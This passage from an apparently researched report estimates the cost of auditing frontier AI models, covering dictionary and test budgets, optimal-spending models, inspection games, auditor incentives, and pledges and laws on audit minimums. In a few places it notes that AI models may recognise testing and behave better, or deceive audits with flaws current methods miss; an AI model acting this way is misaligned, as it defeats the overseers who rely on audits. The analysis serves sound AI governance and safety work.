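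These shares are somewhat too high because the audit figure includes staff, while the R&D figure covers only compute. The older Epoch AI study estimated that R&D staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Adding staff to the denominator would therefore lower the last row by 29 to 49%. The reduction is probably smaller today because spending on compute has grown so much since then.

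OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. If the split is the same in 2026, R&D will get about $25 billion. Ten middle audits would cost 0.4% of that, and ten high ones 6.6%.

The high audit also looks less alarming when measured in chip time. At 50% utilisation, training the 1,500 dictionaries would take about 79 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to train them all in about two days. A leading developer clearly has enough compute to train the dictionaries, though that doesn't mean they are worth training.

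### Why tests shrink and dictionaries may not

Training the frontier model took about 1,200 times as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, but a set of 780 hacking attempts costs only six times as much on the frontier model, even at AISI's maximum price. A test needs the same number of tasks and attempts however much the developer spent on training, so the tests in the middle audit, including those on fine-tuned copies, fall from 3% of the Gemma run to 0.16% of the frontier run. Tests exceed 1% of the frontier run only in the high audit, where most of the money goes on attempts of a billion tokens each.

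The dictionary share depends on how the auditor chooses the size of the dictionaries. A layer of a plain transformer has about 12W² parameters, where W is its width, and a dictionary with F features has 2WF. With S dictionaries per layer, each trained on T tokens, and a model trained on D tokens, the share of the model's training compute is

(S × 2WF ÷ 12W²) × (T ÷ D) = SFT ÷ 6WD

The number of layers cancels out of the formula, which gives 1.8% for the 126 large Gemma Scope dictionaries. This is somewhat higher than the 1.3% calculated from their actual sizes, because Gemma's layers have more parameters than a plain transformer's.

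If F and T stay fixed, the share falls as models become wider and train on more text. A suite with as many features per dictionary and as many training tokens as Gemma Scope would take about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP on the frontier model, or 0.1% of the final run instead of 15%. It would probably describe the larger model worse, because larger models need more features to reach the same error.

An auditor who wants every feature has to increase F and T with the model. In OpenAI's experiments, ten times as many features took about 45 times as much compute, so W × D would also have to grow 45-fold to keep the share constant. A dictionary of a billion features for a single site would take between 0.4 and 5 times the compute of the frontier run, depending on how fast the dictionary's training data has to grow. Covering all 300 sites would take 120 to 1,400 times the compute of the run. Whether the share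 rises or falls from one model to the next depends on how many more features the larger model has, which nobody knows.

### What would push the total past 1%, 10% and 20%

The middle audit already exceeds 1% of the final run's cost because of its 100 dictionaries. With one dictionary, it would cost $1.7 million, or 0.34%. The table starts from that smaller audit and changes one input at a time until the total reaches each threshold.

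| Input | Starting value | Total reaches 1% | Total reaches 10% | Total reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 1 | 36 | 510 | 1,050 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 290 million | 3.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 57 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Behavioural audits | 2,300 | 77,000 | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |

Training dictionaries is the most likely way for an audit to exceed 20%. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release, counting all its versions, already has about twice as many dictionaries as a suite of 1,050 would, though they are far smaller than the ones assumed here.

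Token budgets could plausibly push the total past 1% now, since AISI reports that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens per attempt. At a billion tokens per attempt, the total is 3%. AISI roughly estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens, so a large set of such tasks could bring the total to 10%. But an attempt of 3.5 billion tokens would take 81 days at the writing speed assumed earlier, so time before release would probably be a tighter limit than cost. These percentages assume AISI's maximum price per token. At the average price of $10 per 50 million tokens, auditors could use six times as many tokens before reaching the same percentages.

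Running more attempts per task is a poor reason to exceed 10%, because attempts beyond the first few dozen hardly improve the estimate of an average score. An auditor might want several hundred attempts to catch a rare success, but probably only on a few dangerous tasks.

Behavioural audits cost more than 20% as much as the training run only if the developer wants to rule out rare failures by running a very large number of tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. At $44 each, they would cost $132 million, or 26% of the cost of the training run.

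Raising two inputs together can increase the total much more than the table shows, because the cost of tests depends on tokens multiplied by attempts. With 290 million tokens and 57 attempts per task, the total is nearly 5% of the cost of the training run, though either change alone brings it to only 1%. Fine-tuned copies also multiply the cost of tests. Repeating a set of billion-token tests on 30 copies would cost $28 million, or 5.6% of the run, and the high audit avoids this only by giving the copies a smaller budget. Extra dictionaries only add their own cost to the total.

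### What developers are known to spend

There is little to compare these totals with. Developers rarely state the compute for any kind of safety work as a share of a model's training compute. Gemma Scope is an exception, but it was a research project on a small model. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent $160,000 on their results on refined audits, which is of the same order as the $100,000 for behavioural audits in the middle column. However, they spent it on developing a method, not on checking a model before release.

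Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest $400 million or more a year in evaluating Anthropic's models. This is the largest relevant sum, enough for 36 middle audits or two high ones. It is about 1% of Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, estimates at close to $40 billion a year. However, the $400 million is a plan, half of it comes from Accenture, and nobody has published how much will go to compute. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its compute to alignment research was also a plan, not a record of spending.

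Company accounts rarely show how much was spent on audits. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' costs into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else. It puts Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports of what the company spent on training models. That figure may include audits before release, and 36 middle audits would have cost a tenth of it. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic spent more or less than that on audits.

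Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is some evidence of the company's attitude but weak evidence about its budget, since a company has reasons to take that tone with investors.

Publication counts are easier to get and tempting to use instead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic result surprised Finke, who noted that the company's other teams might have started publishing more.

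Readers of the study pointed out further problems. The count missed safety work that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, which would understate Anthropic's share. Developers also rarely publish research that makes their best language models more capable, so the total omits much of the work that competes with safety research for chips. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to such models, which lowers its share.

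Even a perfect count of publications would not measure compute. A paper about a probe that cost two cents to train counts as much as the paper about Gemma Scope, which cost about $73,000.

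## How much auditing is worth paying for

An audit is worth buying if the harm it prevents would cost more than the audit. The $11 million audit in the middle column could therefore be too expensive or far too small, depending on which flaws it might catch and what happens after it finds them.

### The simplest model

Suppose that a model has a serious flaw with probability p, and that releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of L. An audit that costs a misses the flaw with probability m(a). If the developer fixes whatever the audit finds, and fixing it costs nothing, the expected total cost is

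a + p × L × m(a)

The best budget is the one at which another dollar of auditing reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. It depends on the shape of m. In the simplest case, each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of a miss:

m(a) = e^(−ka)

a* = ln(pLk) ÷ k

Here a* is the best budget, and k measures how effective the audit is. If k is 0.1 per $1 million, each extra $1 million catches almost a tenth of the flaws that would otherwise get through. With that k, a p of 1% and an L of $10 billion, the best budget is $23 million, which leaves a 10% chance of missing the flaw. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds another $23 million, so the best budget for a $100 billion loss is $46 million. If the loss is below $1 billion, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar.

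This curve describes repeated tests for one kind of flaw. If the flaw shows up in a fraction f of tests and each test costs c, then k is f ÷ c. The value above would fit a flaw that shows up in one of every 400,000 tests when each test costs $25.

An auditor rarely knows f in advance. Tests quickly catch the flaws that show up often, and the remaining ones are harder to find, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If k varies between flaws according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that are always positive, the average chance of a miss is

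m(a) = (1 + a ÷ a₀)^(−b)

a* = a₀ × [(pLb ÷ a₀)^(1 ÷ (b + 1)) − 1]

The table uses a₀ = $10 million and b = 1, which keeps the average k at 0.1 per $1 million.

| Loss if the audit misses the flaw | Best budget, same k for every flaw | Best budget, k varies |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $23 million | $22 million |
| $100 billion | $46 million | $90 million |
| $1 trillion | $69 million | $306 million |

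The two curves agree when the stakes are moderate and differ by a factor of four at the highest loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes a similar power law for everyday accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice, and notes that Gordon and Loeb used the same form in 2002 for spending on computer security.

The second curve is probably more realistic for AI audits, but nobody has measured k, a₀ or b for a frontier model, and p and L are guesses. Whatever their values, the best budget on either curve is at most 37% of the expected loss, p × L. A developer who puts the expected loss at $100 million should therefore spend at most $37 million on auditing, however good the audit is.

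### Why training cost drops out

Neither formula includes the cost of training the model. An auditing budget of $23 million is 4.6% of the cost of a $500 million training run, but 48 times the cost of training Gemma 2 9B. If both models could do the same damage and were equally hard to audit, they should get the same auditing budget.

Training cost is at best a proxy for the stakes. Models that cost more to train tend to be more capable and have more users, so p and L are usually higher, but neither tracks training cost closely. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and auditing at a fixed share of training compute would have given GPT-5 a smaller audit for that reason alone.

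A fixed share would be wrong even if the potential loss grew in exact proportion to training cost. If a $500 million model could cause a $10 billion loss and a $5 billion model a $100 billion loss, the best share to spend on auditing would fall from 4.6% to 0.9% on the first curve and from 4.3% to 1.8% on the second.

If larger models are harder to audit, training cost could indirectly raise or lower the best audit budget. With a $10 billion loss on the first curve, halving k raises the best budget from $23 million to $32 million, because the developer has to spend more to reach a tolerable risk. Cutting k to a tenth lowers the best budget to zero, because any audit would then cost more than it saves.

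Factors other than money also determine k. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could see. For measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer, access to the model's hidden layers was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see.

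An auditor can therefore sometimes, but not always, make up for poor access with more compute. These results are little help in setting dollar budgets, because "compute" in the experiments meant the size of the auditing network, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters. The models in the first two audits were also small classifiers.

### A finding has to change a decision

Fixing a flaw or holding back a model can be expensive. If it costs F, a perfect audit is worth

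p × (L − F)

to a developer who would otherwise release the model. With a 1% chance of a flaw, a loss of $10 billion and a $1 billion cost of holding back, this is $90 million. Now suppose that the audit also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, and the developer holds those back too. The false alarms cost about $50 million on average, so the audit is worth only $40 million.

A developer that ignores bad results gains nothing from an audit. If it would act on only one finding in ten, the audit prevents a tenth as much loss, and the best budget in the $10 billion example falls from $23 million to zero. A developer therefore has a reason to decide before the audit which results would delay or restrict a release.

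Audits can also be valuable to a developer who would otherwise withhold the model. Suppose a release would earn $500 million but carries an expected loss of $1 billion. Without more information, the developer should withhold the model. If 99% of such models are sound, a perfect audit would let the developer release the sound ones safely, which is worth an average of $495 million per model audited.

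### Flaws that audits miss

Some flaws may be impossible to find with current methods. If these make up a fraction u of serious flaws, the first curve becomes

m(a) = u + (1 − u) × e^(−ka)

If u is 50% and the loss is $10 billion, the best budget falls from $23 million to $16 million, and an expected loss of at least $50 million remains however much the developer spends. A new method that reduced u to 25% would save about $21 million per model, after paying for the larger audit it would justify. Research on better methods could therefore be a better use of money than more tests. u may be substantial, since no tool did much better than conversation on the hardest models in AuditBench.

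A second auditor helps less if it has the same blind spots as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an AI auditor built on the same model as its target is likely to miss the same faults. If two checks each miss 10% of flaws independently, 1% of flaws get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%. Anthropic's finding that Claude isn't lenient toward itself is reassuring about bias but doesn't rule out shared blind spots.

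Passing an audit can also make people careless. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flaws, but customers respond to a clean result by giving the model access to systems where a failure would do ten times as much damage. The expected loss is then the same as with no audit, and the developer has paid for the audit as well. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a test result as only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, with a larger gap between the two when tests are less sensitive. Someone who reads the result as an estimate will be too confident that the model is safe.

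The danger is greatest when an audit exists mainly for show. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that companies and their auditors can share an interest in looking rigorous. In its model, such audits achieve little, and an audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access, right to publish and means of enforcement.

### Who bears the loss

The formula gives the best budget for society if L includes everyone's losses, but a developer will naturally count only its own. If the developer bears a fraction s of the loss, its best budget on the first curve is

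a* = ln(s × pLk) ÷ k

If a developer bears 10% of a $100 billion loss, it would spend $23 million on auditing instead of $46 million under the first curve, and $22 million instead of $90 million under the second. The gap is therefore larger when hard-to-find flaws matter most. If the loss were $10 billion, the same developer would spend nothing under either curve.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that deploy AI agents. A breach can spread to customers and partners, so a company that counts only its own losses may give agents more power than is good for society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who postpones a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

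Bankruptcy limits the share of harm a developer can bear. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI companies are worth, and that raising court judgments above that value adds no deterrence.

Even when accidents are smaller, a developer can have too little reason to invest in safety. Tsoy analyses a market in which one developer sells an AI model to several competing companies. The developer may spend too little on safety because it captures only part of the benefit to its customers. The customers tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, since each wants an advantage over the others. In Tsoy's analysis, a required minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

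These arguments are the economic case for outside rules. They don't show that developers spend too little, because nobody knows what they spend or how large p × L is. Developers also have private reasons to audit, such as protecting their reputation and finding faults that would annoy customers.

### When the audited party adapts

So far we have treated p as fixed, but a developer who expects a weak audit may take more risks, and a model can learn during training to pass whatever checks it is given. Economists study such situations as inspection games.

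*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example from data protection. A company has 20 safeguards, and an auditor inspects eight of them, with an 80% chance of noticing a fault in each one inspected. The chance of catching one particular faulty safeguard is

(8 ÷ 20) × 0.8 = 0.32

If each yearly audit has a 32% chance of catching a fault, the chance that at least one of three audits catches it is 1 − 0.68³, or 69%. The auditor can improve these odds by using better checks or by inspecting the safeguards most likely to be faulty. A frontier developer may release several models in three years, so a fault that the first audit misses may cause harm before a later audit catches it.

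The company also reacts to the auditor. Suppose that a developer gains $10 million by cutting a corner and pays a $100 million penalty if an audit catches it. An audit costs $1 million, always finds the violation, and is worth $20 million to the auditor if there is one to find. If the auditor never inspects, the developer always cuts the corner. If the auditor always inspects, the developer behaves, and inspecting becomes a waste of money. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random:

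chance of an audit = gain ÷ penalty = 10%

chance of a violation = cost of an audit ÷ value of a catch = 5%

Doubling the penalty halves the chance of an audit but leaves the chance of a violation at 5%, a result called the paradox of penalties. Halving the cost of an audit reduces the chance of a violation to 2.5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but people also broke the rules less than the theory predicts.

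Agarwal and colleagues study the same game between two language models, one that writes code and one that looks for bugs in it. In their theory, no fixed set of rewards kept the coder honest without making the auditor check too little or too aggressively, so they adjusted the rewards during training. This reduced confident wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

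An auditor can avoid the paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance. In the example above, a binding promise to audit slightly more than 10% of the time makes cutting the corner unprofitable, at an average cost of about $100,000 per developer. *Audit Games* (2013) finds that the auditor does better with such a commitment than in any equilibrium without one, even if the strategy is public. The auditor can publish the chance of each check without revealing which checks it will run.

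*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for people who may lie to obtain benefits or loans. If the auditor commits to an audit policy first, higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the auditor worse off. The proof assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, but AI audits can miss violations. If an audit catches only 32% of violations, the auditor in the example has to inspect 31% of the time instead of 10%.

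### Giving auditors a reason to look

Weil expects auditors whom developers choose and pay to become lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting harm. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

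Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If an insurer covers only $20 billion of a $1 trillion loss, its best auditing budget on the first curve is $30 million, compared with $69 million for society. Weil acknowledges that the insurer has no more at stake in extreme cases than a paid auditor does, and wants public oversight of those risks.

Another option is to pay auditors for catching violations. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares such bounties with a payment that every private regulator receives but loses if the government later finds wrongdoing the regulator missed. Under bounties, a regulator that deters violations earns nothing. The second scheme avoids this problem but needs someone to check the regulators' work.

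MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a simpler suggestion from Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, who wrote on X that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. He also raised the idea of an industry fund. Either would make an auditor's income depend less on a particular developer's approval.

### What society might spend on the largest risks

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to the danger that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person.

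In the model, people divide their income y between consumption and spending x on reducing the risk. They maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, V is the value of their future lives, β discounts the future and δ is the chance of extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α measures how effective the spending is. The risk follows the exponential curve from the audit model, plus a part that spending cannot remove.

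In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
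| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending was too ineffective. The best audit budget is likewise zero when pLk is below 1. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount is far more than anyone spends now.

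Nobody knows how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, and this is the estimate's main weakness. Jones chose the range for that number without data from any safety programme, and the result depends heavily on it. The estimate also covers every way of reducing the risk, so it can't be used to work out what share should go to auditing. Even at $166 million each, the highest total estimated earlier for auditing a frontier model, $310 billion would pay for more than 1,800 audits a year, far more than there are frontier models to audit.

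Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should spend much more but doubts that it will. The US has spent perhaps $3 billion on defence against asteroids. By Chevalier's rough estimate, this values an American life at about $750,000, while Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. Spending may be low because people don't regard extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or because they find small risks hard to judge. Countries can also let others pay, since protection against extinction benefits everyone.

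*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) raises other objections. Surveys of experts may give biased estimates of the risk, and many proposals for reducing it would also slow AI development, an effect the model leaves out. The model also includes only a single decision, while people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. That seems to strengthen the case for auditing, especially before steps a developer can't reverse, such as publishing an AI model's weights.

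### What other industries spend on checking

Checking takes a large share of the cost in some industries and a tiny share in others. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spent about $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, and that 69% of it went on human trials. The audit share is the amount spent on checking divided by the amount spent on everything else, which is 224% for drugs. Surveys of chip designers have found that verification takes around half of project time, which would be an audit share of about 100%.

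At the other extreme, Brundage and colleagues report that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron reported about $101 billion in revenue for 2000, so the audit cost 0.025% of revenue. Revenue is a poor basis for comparison because much of Enron's reported revenue was an artefact of its accounting.

These percentages don't apply to AI, but some of the reasons behind them do. Chip designers check so much before manufacture because they can't patch a fault in a finished chip. A developer can usually update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Drug trials are expensive partly because patients need months or years to show an effect, whereas a developer can run thousands of audits in parallel. Regulators also use trial results to decide whether a company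 may sell the drug, so the results have obvious value. Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Financial auditing is a closer match for the problem of deception. Brundage and colleagues say that financial audits have rarely been good at detecting deliberate fraud, though the public tends to expect them to catch it. They recommend either stating plainly that an AI audit doesn't cover some kinds of deception or paying for unusually deep access and thorough tests.

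The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of judging checks by their volume. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96% of the plane's parts on behalf of the US regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees responsible for this work reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

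## Pledges, laws and proposals for a minimum

No known law or bill sets a minimum share of compute for auditing AI models. The two best-known percentages come from a promise by OpenAI and an appeal by a group of researchers, and both concern safety work in general. Official rules cover who must audit and how often in more detail than how much auditing they must do.

| Measure | Legal force | What it fixes |
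|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | none | 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for alignment research |
| Call by Bengio, Hinton and others, October 2023 | none | one third of AI research budgets, for safety and ethical use |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | voluntary way to comply with a binding law | a suggested length of time, but no amount of compute, money or staff |
| AI Assurance Levels, January 2026 | none | kinds of access and rough durations, but no compute or money |
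| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | binding | one outside audit a year from 2028, but no compute or money |
| White House accord, September 2026 | voluntary | four layers of checks, including an outside auditor, but no amounts; deadlines followed only in December |

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company.

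OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total compute never came close to the promised level. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. A daily.dev summary of a later New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share of compute at 1 to 2%.

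OpenAI replied in 2024 that the 20% was always for safety work across the company and that it still upheld the commitment. That interpretation is generous, because the announcement promised the compute to "this effort" while introducing the team. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept the commitment under either interpretation, because it has not published the figures.

The unclear wording makes a large difference. Suppose a developer has 100 chips on the day of such a pledge and doubles the number every year, for a total of 1,500 chip-years over four years. Reserving 20 chips throughout would use 80 chip-years, or 5.3% of the total. Reserving five would use 20 chip-years, or 1.3%. On the weaker reading, a fast-growing developer could keep a "20%" pledge by reserving about the share that the New Yorker reportedly found, though it is unclear what that share was measured against.

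### One third of research budgets

A group of researchers that included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked for much more. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which first circulated in October 2023 and was published in the journal Science in May 2024, they called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use.

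If OpenAI spends $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026, as estimated earlier, a third of that is $8.3 billion, enough for 50 of the most expensive audits in the total above. That is far more than a developer could use on its own models, so the proposal makes sense only as a budget for safety research in general, including research on better audit methods.

### Time and compute in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code comes closer to an audit minimum than any of the American measures. Signatories must give evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as adequate staff, engineering support and access to the model.

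The Code sets no number for "adequate" compute or staff, but it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That would give the testers in the earlier example, who shared one connection for five days, much more time. Over four weeks, each of the four testers could process about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of what the large hacking test might use.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on trusting the company and needs more access.

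| Level | Duration | Some of the access it requires | When it would be feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | usually a few weeks | several versions of the model, its reasoning, and the ability to switch off safety filters | already |
| AAL-2 | at least months | records of how the company allocates compute, internal documents, staff interviews | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | several years | the internals of every model, detailed compute accounts | possibly early 2027 |
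| AAL-4 | continuous | full access to the organisation, inspections at short notice, tests of hardware for tampering | possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its dates for the top two levels assume that large investments start soon.

The levels matter for any minimum based on a share of compute because someone has to check the share. An AAL-2 auditor can read the allocation records but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and could miss an undisclosed training run. At AAL-3, the accounts would carry cryptographic proof of where the compute went, which should expose most large omissions. A government that required a compute share today could check it only against records the developer had prepared.

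### Audit duties in the United States

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its House of Representatives passed the law, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

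Each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the task as checking whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls help it do so. This appears to be an audit of the company's conduct, which an auditor might complete mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff, with little or no new testing of a model.

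Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The penalties are small for these companies, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). If Illinois added a compute minimum with the same penalties, a developer could save money by paying a $3 million fine instead of buying an $11 million audit.

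Bills in Congress would also require audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these audits would take place twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would set duties that depend on the developer's size, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the act in September.

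According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give federal testers a right to examine the most capable models, whereas the current arrangement is voluntary and allows up to 30 days before release. But the act would not let the government block a release or make the developer fix what the testers found.

The lack of quantities may be partly due to lawmakers' focus on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in US states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. A developer can satisfy such a rule by describing its tests, even if it runs few.

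### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

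In December, a White House statement gave the deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no date by which the auditors must finish.

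Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but is right about these omissions. A developer could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of a few documents.

### What five kinds of minimum would demand

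A legislature could set a minimum for audit compute in several ways. The table applies them to two hypothetical developers that each release one model a year. The frontier developer spends $500 million on its final training run and $5 billion on R&D compute. The small developer spends $480,000 on its final training run, the estimated cost of training Gemma 2 9B, and $4.8 million on R&D compute. The rates in the table are only examples.

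| Minimum | Frontier developer | Share of its final run | Small developer | Share of its final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the final run | $25 million | 5% | $24,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% of R&D compute | $25 million | 5% | $24,000 | 5% |
| A levy for an $84 million fund | $8.4 million | 1.7% | $8,000 | 1.7% |
| A schedule based on abilities and use | $20 million | 4% | $20,000 | 4% |
| 3 million basic behavioural audits without a failure | $4.6 million | 0.9% | $3 million | 625% |
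| A hacking test run until scores level off | $374,000 | 0.07% | $780 | 0.16% |

Both developers contribute similar shares under a percentage or a levy. A rule that requires the audit to reach a particular result can cost the small developer several times what it spent on training, or almost nothing, depending on the result.

### A share of the final run

With five percent of the cost of its final training run, the frontier developer could pay for two of the middle audits priced earlier and have money left over. With the same share of its own run's cost, the small developer could afford only the cheapest audit.

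Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly well if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. If they have to infer it from test scores, they are typically off by a factor of 2.2, so an auditing budget that appears to be 5% of training compute could be 2% or 11%. Auditing compute is harder to check, since developers hardly ever publish it.

The easiest way to game this rule is to split a model into versions. Suppose the frontier developer spends $480 million on a base model that it never releases, then $5 million each on four versions that it does. If the rule counts only the training specific to each version, the developer must spend $250,000 on auditing each one, or $1 million in total instead of $25 million. Counting the full base model each time would make the opposite error, requiring $97 million to audit four very similar models.

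A sensible rule would count the base model once and require developers to repeat some tests for every version. But someone would have to decide when a version is different enough to need a full audit. Illinois already faces this problem, because its transparency duty covers "substantially modified" models.

Another weakness is that a developer could meet the minimum with runs whose results nobody examines. For the required $25 million, it could run 16 million basic behavioural audits and read none of the transcripts. Feature dictionaries would make this even easier, because they use a lot of compute and hardly any staff time. At $94,000 each, 266 dictionaries would meet the whole minimum.

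### A share of R&D compute

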